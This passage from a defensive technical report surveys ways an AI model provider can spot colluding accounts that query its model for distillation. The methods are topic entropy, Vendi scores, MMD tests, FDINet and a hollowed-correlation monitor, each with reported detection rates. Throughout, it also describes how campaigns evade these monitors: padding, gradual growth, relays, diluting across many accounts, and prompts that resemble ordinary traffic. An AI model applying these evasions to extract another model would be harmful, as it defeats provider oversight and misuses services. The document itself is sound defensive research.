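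A cap on each payment method would have given DeepSeek accounts that shared a payment method a single allowance between them. It would have done little against Alibaba's first pool of accounts, whose operators used virtual payment cards. It would also cause problems for a university that pays for forty research groups from one billing account, because one group's large experiment could use up the allowance for all forty.

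The provider can reduce the harm to honest customers by starting with low limits and raising them after a review, in which it can ask what the customer is building. But an operator can apply through a company that looks legitimate, such as MiniMax's shell company, and a small firm with an urgent project may have to wait for the review.

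## What do diversity and entropy reveal once queries are pooled?

A provider can pool the queries of many accounts and measure how widely they spread over topics. Groups of accounts that look alike when each account is examined separately can differ greatly once their queries are pooled. An unusually narrow or broad spread may indicate a distillation campaign, but some innocent groups produce the same spread, and the provider can only see it by pooling the right accounts.

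### Entropy over topics

The provider first sorts queries into topics, for example by grouping embeddings that lie close together. If topic i receives a share p<sub>i</sub> of the queries, the entropy of the pool is

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>

Entropy, H, is zero if every query concerns the same topic, and highest if all topics are equally common. The effective number of topics, exp(H), is easier to interpret. A pool that uses ten topics equally has ten effective topics. If one topic made up 90% of the queries and the other nine shared the rest equally, the pool would have only about 1.7 effective topics.

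Suppose each account sends 12 queries in a week, four on each of three topics. Every account then has a topic entropy of H = ln 3 = 1.10, or three effective topics, whether or not it belongs to a campaign. Measuring each account's entropy separately would therefore not distinguish campaign accounts from the others.

Fifty ordinary accounts send 600 queries between them. If they spread their queries as evenly as possible over 100 topics, half the topics get eight queries and half get four. The pooled entropy is then 4.55, or about 94.5 effective topics. Fifty colluding accounts that keep to ten topics together send 60 queries on each topic, so their pooled entropy is ln 10 = 2.30, or ten effective topics.

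Real users wouldn't spread out so evenly. If each ordinary account picked its three topics at random, about 22 of the 100 topics would get no queries, and the effective number of topics would drop to about 69. It would drop further if some topics were more popular than others, but it would probably stay well above ten.

Low entropy doesn't prove collusion, however. Fifty students might share a problem set that covers ten topics and each ask about three of them. If together they also send 60 queries on each topic, their pooled entropy is 2.30, the same as the campaign's. Entropy depends only on the topic shares, so it can't distinguish the class from the campaign.

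### Similarity and duplicates

Entropy also depends on how the provider divides queries into topics. If the provider treats mathematics as one topic, a campaign that collects ten branches of mathematics has an entropy of zero. If it divides mathematics finely, ten neighbouring topics in algebra count as much as ten unrelated subjects.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid this problem by measuring the similarity of every pair of items directly. For n prompts, they fill an n × n table K with similarities, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They then calculate the eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub> of K/n, a set of numbers that add up to one and play the part of the topic shares:

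Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ<sub>i</sub> ln λ<sub>i</sub>)

The Vendi score is the effective number of different prompts. Two unrelated prompts score 2, and two identical ones score 1. Two prompts with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75, and two with a similarity of 0.9 score about 1.22. If prompts have a similarity of 1 within each topic and 0 between topics, the Vendi score equals exp(H).

The idea comes from ecology, where researchers use the same exponential to count the effective number of species in a population. Friedman and Dieng tested their version on molecules, images and text, but not on API traffic. The time needed to calculate it normally grows with the cube of the number of prompts. If similarity is a dot product of embeddings, the time grows only in proportion to that number, so a provider could calculate it for large pools.

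*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores that weight common and rare items differently. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts are copies of one template and the other 500 are unrelated to it and to each other. The ordinary Vendi score is about 45. The score of order 0.1, which is sensitive to rare items, is about 465. The score of infinite order, which is the most sensitive to duplicates, is 2. A provider could use the infinite-order score to look for templates and a low-order score to measure breadth.

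A simpler measure is the near-duplicate rate, the share of prompt pairs whose similarity exceeds a cutoff. The fixed prompt that Alibaba's software added to every request would have raised this rate sharply if the provider had embedded whole requests. A company that sends one template from several accounts also raises the rate, while an operator who removes similar prompts to get more varied training data lowers it.

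### Coverage and information gain

A provider can also estimate how much a group of users could have learned about the model. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues did this for decision trees in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017; "MLaaS" means machine learning as a service). A decision tree classifies an input through a series of simple tests, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds the answer.

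In their first method, the monitor trains its own tree on the queries and answers of the users it is examining. It then uses this tree to sort a set S of validation examples into leaves and calculates the information gain:

IG = H(S) − Σ (|S<sub>l</sub>| / |S|) H(S<sub>l</sub>)

Here H is the entropy of the examples' true categories, and S<sub>l</sub> is the set of examples that reach leaf l. Suppose half of a set of emails are important and half aren't, so H(S) = 0.69. If the monitor's tree sorts them into two equal groups that are each 90% pure, the entropy within each group is 0.33 and the gain is 0.37. The owner's tree would gain 0.69 if it sorted them perfectly. The users' "extraction status" would then be 53%.

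The second method measures coverage. Each leaf corresponds to a box in the space of possible inputs. For every user and leaf, the monitor stores only the lowest and highest values the user has tried for each feature. These limits mark out a smaller box. The monitor calculates how much of each category's volume the smaller boxes fill, and weights the categories by how common they are.

Both methods can pool queries from several users. Testing every combination of users would take too long, so the monitor starts with the user who has learned the most and keeps adding whichever user contributes the most new information. In one experiment, ten simulated users attacked the same model with 1,000 queries each. The monitor measured coverage of 28% for one user, 51% for three together and 69% for five. Three users with no overlap would have reached 84%.

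All ten users in that experiment were attackers, so it didn't test whether the monitor could distinguish colluders from innocent users. Adding an innocent user to a pool can't reduce the pool's coverage. Coverage measures how much the group could reconstruct if its members shared their answers, and a large group of unrelated customers could reconstruct a lot.

Unlike a decision tree, a language model has no leaves to count. A provider could instead list skills or topics and record how many of them a group's queries have covered, but someone would have to decide what belongs on the list.

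### Why both low and high diversity can be suspicious

A narrow campaign targets one skill, while a broad one collects examples of everything the teacher model can do. The table shows how each would probably differ from the same volume of ordinary traffic.

| Measure | Narrow campaign | Broad campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Topic entropy | lower | higher, if the operator samples topics evenly |
| Vendi score | lower | higher |
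| Near-duplicate rate | higher, unless the operator removes similar prompts | lower, unless the prompts share a template |
| Coverage of all topics | lower | higher |
| Information gain | large for one skill | moderate for many skills |

A broad campaign can be more diverse than ordinary traffic because ordinary users favour some topics. Suppose that half of queries concern ten popular topics and the other half are spread evenly over 90 others. This traffic has 60 effective topics. An operator who sends the same number of prompts on every topic has 100, and one who keeps to ten topics has 10. An alarm that went off only below 60 would miss the broad campaign.

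In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) found this problem in practice. They adapted older detectors to text, including SEAT, which counts similar pairs, and CAP, which measures coverage. When they allowed alarms only in the direction the original method expected, SEAT caught 33.9% of the windows that contained campaign queries and CAP caught 25.3%. Allowing alarms in both directions raised these figures to 78.2% and 64.7%, but it also nearly doubled the share of innocent windows each detector flagged, from about 7% to 13%.

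### The maximum mean discrepancy test

Two pools can have the same entropy and completely different topics. A campaign spread evenly over ten topics has an entropy of 2.30 nats whether those topics are popular with ordinary users or rare. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares the whole distribution of queries in a window with that of ordinary traffic.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) explains the test using a smooth function that is high where one sample lies and low where the other lies. Here, the two samples are the window's queries and ordinary queries. The MMD is the largest difference in average value between the samples that any such function can achieve, given a limit on how sharply it can change. If both samples follow the same distribution, they differ only by chance.

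The provider doesn't have to search for the landscape, because the squared MMD has a simple formula:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two random queries from the window, y and y′ are two random ordinary queries, and E is an average. The kernel k measures similarity. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) interprets the terms as the average similarity within each sample and between the samples. If the window's queries resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary traffic, the first term is large and the last is small.

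With m queries in the window and n ordinary queries, the provider estimates the squared MMD as

[1 / m(m−1)] Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> k(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) + [1 / n(n−1)] Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> k(y<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub>) − [2 / mn] Σ<sub>i,j</sub> k(x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub>)

The first two sums leave out each query's similarity to itself, because including it would bias the estimate upwards. The estimate can therefore fall slightly below zero when the two samples are alike.

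A common kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines what counts as close and is usually the median distance between queries. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the traffic with 60 effective topics, suppose for simplicity that k is 1 for queries on the same topic and 0 otherwise. The average similarity within ordinary traffic is then 0.028. A campaign on ten of the less popular topics has an internal similarity of 0.1 and a similarity to ordinary traffic of 0.006, so its squared MMD is about 0.117. A campaign on the ten popular topics would score 0.028, and the broad campaign, which covers all 100 topics equally, scores 0.018. MMD can therefore detect both unusually low and unusually high diversity, but a campaign is harder to detect if its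 queries are on popular topics.

Mixing in ordinary queries weakens the signal quickly. If campaign queries make up a share ρ of the window, the squared MMD is ρ² times its value for the campaign alone. At a 5% share, it is 1/400 of that value. Random variation in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of queries, so a campaign with half the share takes about four times as many queries to detect.

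The provider also needs a threshold for the MMD. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes the textbook method, in which the tester mixes the two samples, divides them again at random many times and recalculates the MMD each time. The tester then picks a threshold that few of these values exceed. This is valid if the queries are interchangeable when there is no campaign, but this week's ordinary traffic may differ from last month's because school has started. To allow for such changes, a provider can calculate the MMD between many pairs of time windows of ordinary traffic and set the threshold near the top of those values.

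### How well it worked on test data

Liu and colleagues built a detector of this kind for windows of 1,500 queries. They put 80% of their ordinary queries in a reference pool and kept the rest to measure false alarms. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between samples from the pool. To score a new window, the detector compares it with 20 reference samples, using four kernel widths, and averages the results.

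The test used 14 pairings of campaign queries with ordinary ones. One pairing compared medical questions written to extract a model's knowledge with medicine-related chats from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Another compared reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template with the same kind of questions without the template. The other twelve compared campaign queries derived from Wikipedia text with ordinary queries from datasets such as film reviews and news articles.

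Liu and colleagues compared MMD with six other methods, all using the same embeddings and calibrated on the same ordinary queries. PRADA, SEAT and CAP came from research on model extraction. The Mahalanobis method measures how far each query lies from the average ordinary query, and pseudo-energy measures its distance from clusters of ordinary queries. DATE trains a language model to recognise unusual text. The table shows the share of windows each method flagged, by how much of the window came from a campaign.

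| Method | No campaign | 5% campaign | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Pseudo-energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

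MMD had by far the lowest false-alarm rate. The Mahalanobis method caught more of the windows with a 5% campaign, but it also flagged one in seven windows without a campaign. Liu and colleagues lowered the MMD threshold to the 90th percentile on five of the pairings. Detection of 5% campaigns rose from 74.4% to 83.6%, while false alarms rose from zero to 1.6%. MMD would therefore probably do better than the Mahalanobis method if both had the same false-alarm rate.

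A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of ordinary windows, but the detector flagged 0.3%. This is probably because the threshold was set using single comparisons, while each new window's score averaged 20 comparisons and so varied less. When Liu and colleagues used one comparison per window, the detector flagged 5.3%.

The averages also cover large differences between pairings of campaign and ordinary queries. At a 5% share, MMD caught every window with the templated questions and every window in which Wikipedia-derived text was mixed with long film reviews. It caught only 4% of windows when the campaign used Wikipedia sentences and the ordinary queries were questions from SQuAD or BoolQ, two datasets based on Wikipedia. As in the example with popular topics, the campaign was hard to detect because it resembled ordinary traffic.

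Detection also fell with smaller windows. On the five pairings, the detection rate at a 5% share dropped from 74.4% with 1,500 queries to 1.2% with 100. Larger windows take more computing because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of queries, but Gretton and colleagues also describe a faster version whose computing time grows in proportion to the number of queries.

In a test on one of the film-review datasets, Liu and colleagues also simulated an operator who chose prompts closer to ordinary traffic. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%, and the student's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. At shares of 10% or more, the detector still caught every window.

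### What changes with real traffic

These false-alarm rates come from favourable conditions. Liu and colleagues drew their ordinary windows at random from the same datasets as the reference pool, so the windows did not reflect new trends, homework deadlines or company scripts. The older methods also show that a result in one setting may mean little in another. In its original form, PRADA flagged 51.6% of ordinary users' text queries and 49.0% of attackers', which is no better than guessing.

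Khilar tested MMD on whole weeks of WildChat traffic, and it did much worse. A threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary weeks flagged 11.6%. Khilar then added simulated campaigns and counted a detection only when the detector raised an alarm with the campaign and stayed silent without it. MMD detected 60% of campaigns that used generated mathematics problems, 32% of those with generated coding tasks and 1% of those with a broad set of instructions. The colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of each window, so dilution alone doesn't explain the misses.

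Khilar attributes such calibration failures to weekly drift and benign coordination. Shuffling accounts or queries to set a threshold removes that coordination, so the shuffled traffic is smoother than any real week and the threshold is too low. Khilar recommends comparing each week with whole past weeks instead.

Past weeks are a safe reference only if they contain few campaign queries. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding campaign queries to their reference pool. With 1% contamination, the detection rate for windows with a 5% campaign share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% contamination, the detector caught almost none of those windows because they now matched the reference. It also flagged 62.7% of windows with no campaign queries, since their absence now set those windows apart from the reference. A provider that has unknowingly served a campaign for months could therefore end up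 with a detector that treats the campaign as normal.

### Which accounts should the provider pool?

All of these measures describe a pool of queries that the provider has already chosen. Pooling every account is easiest, but it hides small campaigns. For example, the provider might pool the fifty colluding accounts described earlier, which keep to ten topics, with other accounts that send the same number of queries spread evenly over all 100.

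| Other accounts in the pool | Effective topics |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 53.5 |
| 450 | 96.4 |
| 950 | 99.0 |

In a pool of 1,000 accounts, the campaign lowers the effective number of topics by one, which an ordinary news story could also do. In a pool of 100,000, the campaign would supply 0.05% of the queries. The squared MMD would be one ten-thousandth of its value at a 5% share, where MMD already missed two in five windows.

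Smaller pools keep the signal strong, but the provider has to test many of them. If it tested 1,000 pools a week and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would get about ten false alarms a week. It could raise the threshold, but would then miss weaker campaigns.

Choosing a pool by content creates another problem, because a pool of accounts that asked mostly about algebra always has low entropy. The provider would have to compare it with algebra pools from earlier weeks, and would also have to guess that algebra was the operator's target. To find a campaign on an unexpected subject, the provider has to group accounts by their queries without choosing a subject in advance.

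## Can a provider find the colluding accounts from their prompts alone?

A provider can sometimes find colluding accounts from their prompts alone if the campaign collects a narrow set of problems and its accounts make up a large share of the traffic. The best public evidence comes from simulated campaigns inserted into real chat logs. In those tests, a monitor that compared all accounts at once caught campaigns that per-account monitors missed, but it became unreliable when colluding accounts were as rare as they would probably be on a large provider's API.

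### Testing accounts in pairs

The simplest approach is to compare accounts two at a time. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, did this for image classifiers.

FDINet first measures how unusual each query is. For every category, it keeps a set of anchors, which are training images that the model classifies with high confidence. When a client sends a picture that the model labels as an aeroplane, FDINet measures how far its features are from those of each aeroplane anchor at five of the model's layers. With 100 anchors, this gives 500 distances per picture. Queries produced by the same extraction method tend to have similar distances.

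FDINet then sets aside clients whose queries look ordinary and applies a t-test to each remaining pair, u and v:

t = (x̄<sub>u</sub> − x̄<sub>v</sub>) / (s √(1/n<sub>u</sub> + 1/n<sub>v</sub>))

Here x̄ is a client's average distance, n is its number of queries and s measures the spread of the distances. The further t is from zero, the stronger the evidence that the averages differ. FDINet classifies the clients as not colluding if chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 5% of the time, and as colluding otherwise.

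FDINet therefore classifies two clients as colluding unless the data rule it out. The 5% threshold limits how often it misses a colluding pair, but not how often it wrongly links two innocent clients. Innocent clients are most at risk when they have sent few queries, because the test then has too little data to tell them apart. Yao and colleagues gave it 50,000 queries per client, whereas the accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each.

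On a simulated platform with 100 clients, of which 2 to 20 colluded, FDINet judged over 91% of client pairs correctly for each of six attacks. As written, the accuracy formula covers only pairs of clients that the attacker controls, so it doesn't measure how often the test wrongly links innocent clients. If it covered all 4,950 pairs, 91% would be unimpressive, since a detector that never reported collusion would be right about at least 96% of them.

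FDINet also had trouble distinguishing two different attacks that drew on the same collection of images, so clients with similar queries don't necessarily work for the same operator. Yao and colleagues expected the method to transfer to language models, but they tested it only on images.

Testing every pair of accounts can produce many false links even if the test is rarely wrong. A group of 24,000 innocent accounts, the number Anthropic linked to distillation campaigns in February, contains about 288 million pairs. If a test wrongly linked one pair in a thousand, it would produce about 288,000 false links.

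A single pair of accounts also provides little evidence. According to Khilar, if an operator divides a campaign of fixed size at random among K accounts, the correlation between any two of them shrinks in proportion to 1/K. But the number of pairs grows roughly with K², so a detector that combines all the pairs can still find a pattern that is undetectable in any one pair.

### A fingerprint for every account

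Khilar's unreviewed preprint *The Limits of Query Monitoring* describes a monitor that combines the evidence in this way. Each week, it looks for a group of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same direction.

The monitor starts by summarising each account's queries as a topic fingerprint. For account a, each component of the fingerprint is

ρ<sub>a</sub>(ω<sub>j</sub>) = Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(−i ω<sub>j</sub> · φ(x<sub>k</sub>))

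where φ(x<sub>k</sub>) is the embedding of the account's k-th query and ω<sub>j</sub> describes a randomly chosen wave through the space of embeddings. Each query contributes an arrow of length one, which points in a direction that depends on where the query falls on the wave. If an account keeps returning to one subject, its arrows line up. Ten aligned arrows have a combined length of 10, while ten arrows in random directions typically have a combined length of about 3. Khilar used 300 waves. Long waves respond to broad topics, and short ones respond to near-duplicates.

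Popular topics would dominate these fingerprints, so the monitor compares each account with ordinary traffic from the four preceding weeks:

y<sub>a</sub> = V<sup>−1/2</sup>(ρ<sub>a</sub> − n<sub>a</sub>μ) / √n<sub>a</sub>

Here μ is the average contribution of one ordinary query, V describes how those contributions vary, and n<sub>a</sub> is the account's number of queries. An account that asks for help with cover letters doesn't stand out if many people asked for the same help last month. Dividing by √n<sub>a</sub> prevents an account from standing out only because it sends more queries. The reference moves forward each week, so it adjusts to slow changes in what people ask.

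The monitor next places the adjusted fingerprints in a table Y, with one row per account and r columns, and calculates

C = YY<sup>T</sup> / r

Each entry of C is positive if two accounts deviate from ordinary traffic in the same direction and close to zero if their deviations are unrelated. The leading eigenvector of C gives each account a weight, which is largest for the accounts that contribute most to the strongest pattern in C. The monitor's suspect group is the smallest set of accounts that together carry half of the total weight.

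This avoids testing every pair of accounts separately. The monitor can compute the eigenvector from a smaller table whose size depends on the number of fingerprint components, not the number of accounts. Analyzing a week with a few hundred accounts took about 0.2 seconds on one graphics processor.

### Hollowing the matrix

The diagonal of C compares each account with itself, so it measures how unusual the account is on its own. One very unusual user can therefore dominate the leading eigenvector. Suppose accounts A, B and C send mathematics problems for a campaign along with some unrelated queries, and D belongs to an innocent student who asks only about chemistry. Leaving out the division by r, the table might be:

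| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The largest eigenvalue is 9, and its eigenvector gives all the weight to D. The pattern that A, B and C share has an eigenvalue of only 4, so the monitor would pick out the chemistry student.

Hollowing removes each account's own contribution by setting the diagonal to zero. The monitor also rescales the accounts so that they all deviate by the same amount. The entry for A and B becomes 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5:

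| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest eigenvalue is now 1. Its eigenvector divides the weight equally between A, B and C, and gives none to D.

Rescaling also helps against padding, in which an operator mixes ordinary prompts into each colluding account. Padding makes the account's deviation smaller but leaves its direction much the same. If padding halved the deviations of A, B and C, their diagonal entries in the first table would fall to 0.5 and the entries between them to 0.25. The second table would not change, because 0.25 / 0.5 is 0.5. Real padding hurts detection more than this, because the ordinary prompts add random deviations.

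Khilar also subtracts the average deviation of all accounts before hollowing. Otherwise, a topic that became popular across the whole site in the same week, such as an election, could look like collusion.

### Scoring the suspect group

Some group will have the largest weights even in a week without a campaign. The monitor therefore gives the suspect group a two-scale score, which it compares with the scores from past weeks:

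T = log S<sub>broad</sub> − log S<sub>narrow</sub>

S<sub>broad</sub> measures how strongly the group's queries concentrate on broad topics, and S<sub>narrow</sub> measures how strongly they clump into near-duplicates. Both equal 1 for independent ordinary queries. Suppose a campaign that sends thousands of different algebra problems has an S<sub>broad</sub> of 60 and an S<sub>narrow</sub> of 2. Its score is log(60/2), or about 3.4. A company that sends one template from several accounts might have the same S<sub>broad</sub> but an S<sub>narrow</sub> of 40, which gives a score of about 0.4.

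The experiments contradicted Khilar's reason for choosing this score, which was that distillers remove duplicates from their prompts and ordinary groups don't. Adding four rephrasings of each problem reduced detection only from 88% to 80%, and the monitor caught human-written mathematics questions more often than generated ones. It seems to respond to any group whose prompts concentrate on a subject rare in ordinary traffic. It can't identify the reason for that concentration, and benign evaluation scripts also trigger it.

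Because the score compares two properties of the same group, changes in traffic and in the number of accounts largely cancel out. Khilar set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from whole past weeks. A threshold fixed once on early data, meant to produce 1% false alarms, had produced 12% on later weeks.

### Inserting campaigns into real chats

Researchers can measure a detection rate only if they know which accounts are colluding. According to *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026), no public dataset labels hostile use of language models. Providers have reasons not to release one, because it would reveal how much abuse they had failed to stop and show operators which behaviour their detectors recognise.

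Lee simulated a provider's traffic and found that the labels can matter more than the detector. One detector scored 0.993 against the true labels but 0.313 against the delayed and error-prone labels that a provider's staff would have. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding hostile sessions without flagging innocent ones. The detector classified each session separately, so Lee didn't test whether a provider can find colluding groups.

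Khilar instead inserted simulated campaigns into WildChat. WildChat contains no account names, so Khilar treated each hashed IP address (a scrambled version of the user's network address) as an account. The development data contained about a million English messages from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks, and Khilar used the last 24 weeks for testing.

A typical window covered one week and contained 64 to 364 accounts, each with at least ten queries. Khilar replaced 50 of them with colluding accounts that sent the usual total of about 1,640 queries. The prompts came from the same datasets as in the MMD test, or from real WildChat users whose accounts were not in the window.

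Khilar developed several parts of the monitor after seeing results on the 24 development weeks, so those results look better than they would on new data. To correct for this, Khilar froze the code, wrote down 13 predictions and ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. Across the project, 74 of 184 such predictions failed, and Khilar published the failures along with the successes.

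### What the monitor caught

The two-scale score detected most of the narrow campaigns on the development weeks. The table compares the score without hollowing to a test that measures the concentration of the whole window and a test that judges each account separately.

| Campaign | Two-scale score | Whole-window test | Per-account test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems | 93% | 71% | at most 1% |
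| Generated coding tasks | 62% | 46% | 0% |
| Broad set of instructions | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Real prompts on one narrow subject | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Random real prompts | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms, share of campaign-free windows | 0.7% | 4.1% | 5.3% |

The two-scale score almost never detected the broad set of instructions, which covered many subjects that ordinary users also ask about. The monitor is therefore better suited to campaigns that target one skill than to those meant to improve a general-purpose assistant, which might well use such a broad set.

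The difference between the two-scale score and the whole-window test was partly due to their thresholds. When Khilar adjusted both to produce 1% false alarms on the test weeks, the two-scale score caught 80% of the mathematics campaigns and the whole-window test caught 70%. Liu and colleagues' maximum mean discrepancy test caught 58%. A provider couldn't adjust its thresholds this way, because it wouldn't know which weeks were free of campaigns. Across four runs, the two-scale score caught between 79% and 93% of the mathematics campaigns, so small differences in the table mean little.

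The tests on the 17 untouched weeks used only the mathematics dataset, alone and mixed half and half with ordinary prompts. Both versions in the table use the two-scale score, but they choose the suspect group differently.

| Test | Version | Mathematics only | Half ordinary prompts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 252 accounts | plain | 86% | 0% | 1.8% |
| 64 to 252 accounts | hollowed | 100% | 57% | 1.9% |
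| Same, second embedding model | plain | 86% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Same, second embedding model | hollowed | 100% | 89% | 0.3% |
| 260 to 469 accounts | plain | 90% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 260 to 469 accounts | hollowed | 100% | 96% | 0.5% |

Both versions still caught the unmixed campaigns in new data, with a false-alarm rate of up to about twice the intended 1%. Only the hollowed version caught the mixed ones, with a detection rate of 50–57% in the smaller windows across three versions of the campaign. On the development weeks, hollowing had raised detection of mixed campaigns from almost nothing to 46–48%, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from tuning the monitor to one set of weeks.

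Neither version caught the campaign that Khilar designed to be hardest to detect. It consisted of real users' prompts, half of them about mathematics, and the hollowed version flagged it in at most 4% of tests. The campaign tended to score higher than ordinary windows, but not high enough to pass the threshold. The higher scores may be partly an artefact, because Khilar assembled each colluding account from many people's prompts, so it covered a wider mix of subjects than any one person would.

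The false-alarm rates are less certain than they look because Khilar drew many overlapping windows from each week, and these aren't independent. In the smaller windows, only two or three of the 17 weeks produced any false alarms. The hollowed version produced none in 960 development windows, but those came from only 24 weeks, so Khilar calculates that the true rate could still be as high as about 12%.

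The second embedding model wasn't an independent check either, because its developers built it from the first. Khilar didn't test writing style, but a classifier from another part of the study could very accurately distinguish prompts rewritten by a language model from real ones, which suggests that style could provide further evidence.

### From a few accounts to the rest

In the groups that the plain version flagged on the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts were colluding. But the groups contained only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, or roughly 6 to 16 out of 50. A provider could investigate the flagged accounts with some confidence, but if it banned only them, most of the campaign would continue. Khilar notes in a later preprint that an alarm based on content identifies only the accounts whose questions exposed them.

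An operator can also influence which accounts the plain version flags. When Khilar concentrated the most distinctive prompts in five accounts, the plain version flagged none of the other 45. On the untouched weeks, the hollowed version still flagged 49% to 59% of the remaining colluding accounts, because it uses only the direction of each account's deviation, not its size.

If the provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts, perhaps because they shared a payment card, it can use the hollowed matrix to look for the others. Khilar started with 30% of the colluding accounts and added the 50 accounts most strongly correlated with them. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, the resulting list included 96% to 100% of the campaign. This is much easier than finding the campaign from scratch, because the provider doesn't have to work out which of many unusual groups to investigate.

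The experiment made the task easier still by assuming that the provider knew the size of the campaign. A real provider that has found 15 accounts doesn't know whether 35 or 3,500 remain. Even in the experiment, where the campaign had 50 accounts, adding 50 to the 15 already known would give a list of 65 with at least 15 innocent accounts. The experiment also started with 30% of the campaign's accounts known, which is the most a provider would get from the plain version's own alarms.

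### When colluding accounts are rare

In the main tests, colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of each window, far more than a large provider would see. To test smaller shares, Khilar kept the campaign the same size and added ordinary accounts from other weeks of the year. The table shows the detection rates when Khilar used the test data to set every threshold for a 1% false alarm rate.

| Accounts | Colluding share | Plain | Hollowed | Hollowed, up to 20 groups | Same, half ordinary prompts |
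|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% | 17% |

The campaign's own accounts would still have scored above the plain version's threshold in every population. The monitor failed because it selected the wrong group to score. A larger population contains more innocent groups whose members deviate together, and some of them displaced the campaign from the leading eigenvector.

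Random noise was not the main problem. For K colluding accounts among A accounts, with r fingerprint components, their average correlation has to exceed

√(A / r) / K

to stand out from chance correlations. With 10,000 accounts, 50 of them colluding, and 600 components, the minimum is 0.08. The actual correlation was 0.61. The same formula gives 0.26 for 100,000 accounts, so a campaign like this would still stand out from noise there, although other groups could outrank it.

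Khilar's remedy was to score a group from each of up to 20 eigenvectors and keep the highest score. The results in the table are good, but only because Khilar set the thresholds using information a provider wouldn't have. With thresholds based on past data, the best version produced 5% false alarms instead of 1%. In populations of 5,000 to about 7,500 accounts, it caught 53% to 100% of the unmixed campaigns and 3% to 10% of those with ordinary prompts mixed in. Detection could be harder in real traffic, because accounts active at the same time can react to the same news or homework deadlines, whereas the test accounts were taken from different weeks.

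Khilar concluded that no detector in the study was both powerful and properly calibrated when the colluding share was 2.5% or less. Dividing the accounts into many small windows doesn't solve this. When Khilar did so and each window contained only one colluding account, every detector failed in all 352 tests because there was no group left to find.

These results don't translate directly to the largest known campaigns, which used thousands of accounts. Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 on its busiest day. If a provider had 140,000 active accounts that day, 3,500 would be 2.5% of them. On a larger service the share would be lower, but thousands of accounts with a common pattern should be easier to distinguish from noise than fifty, though Khilar didn't test a campaign of that size. Alibaba's fixed prompt would also have made detection easier. When Khilar put the generated mathematics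 problems behind a fixed template, the monitor caught 94% of the campaigns.

### Gradual growth, relays and missing accounts

Like MMD, the monitor works badly if campaign queries have contaminated its reference, which happens when a campaign grows gradually. On the untouched weeks, gradual growth reduced the detection rate from 98% to 32% for the hollowed version and from 80% to 2% for one form of the plain version. Khilar recommends keeping an old reference alongside the current one. On the development weeks, this raised the plain version's detection rate from 12% to 44% but also produced 5.2% false alarms.

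A relay is a more basic problem because real users write its prompts. Suppose that in one week out of ten, an innocent group behaves exactly like the accounts in a campaign. Any test is as likely to flag that group as it is to flag the campaign. If the provider allows false alarms in only 1% of weeks, the test can catch the campaign in at most 10% of weeks. More generally, the maximum detection rate is the permitted false-alarm rate divided by how often such a group appears.

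This limit applies to a relay only if its accounts look just like ordinary users' accounts. If the relay mixes many customers' conversations in one account or forwards only the most valuable requests, its accounts may have an unusual combination of subjects. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, so the monitor's ability to recognise one hasn't been measured.

Using IP addresses to stand in for accounts also adds uncertainty. People at a university or in a household can share one IP address, and a person who uses a VPN can have several, so some of the heavy users in the data may have been groups of people, and some of the innocent groups may have been one person. WildChat also consists of conversations with a chatbot, whereas much API traffic comes from software that sends prompts built from templates.

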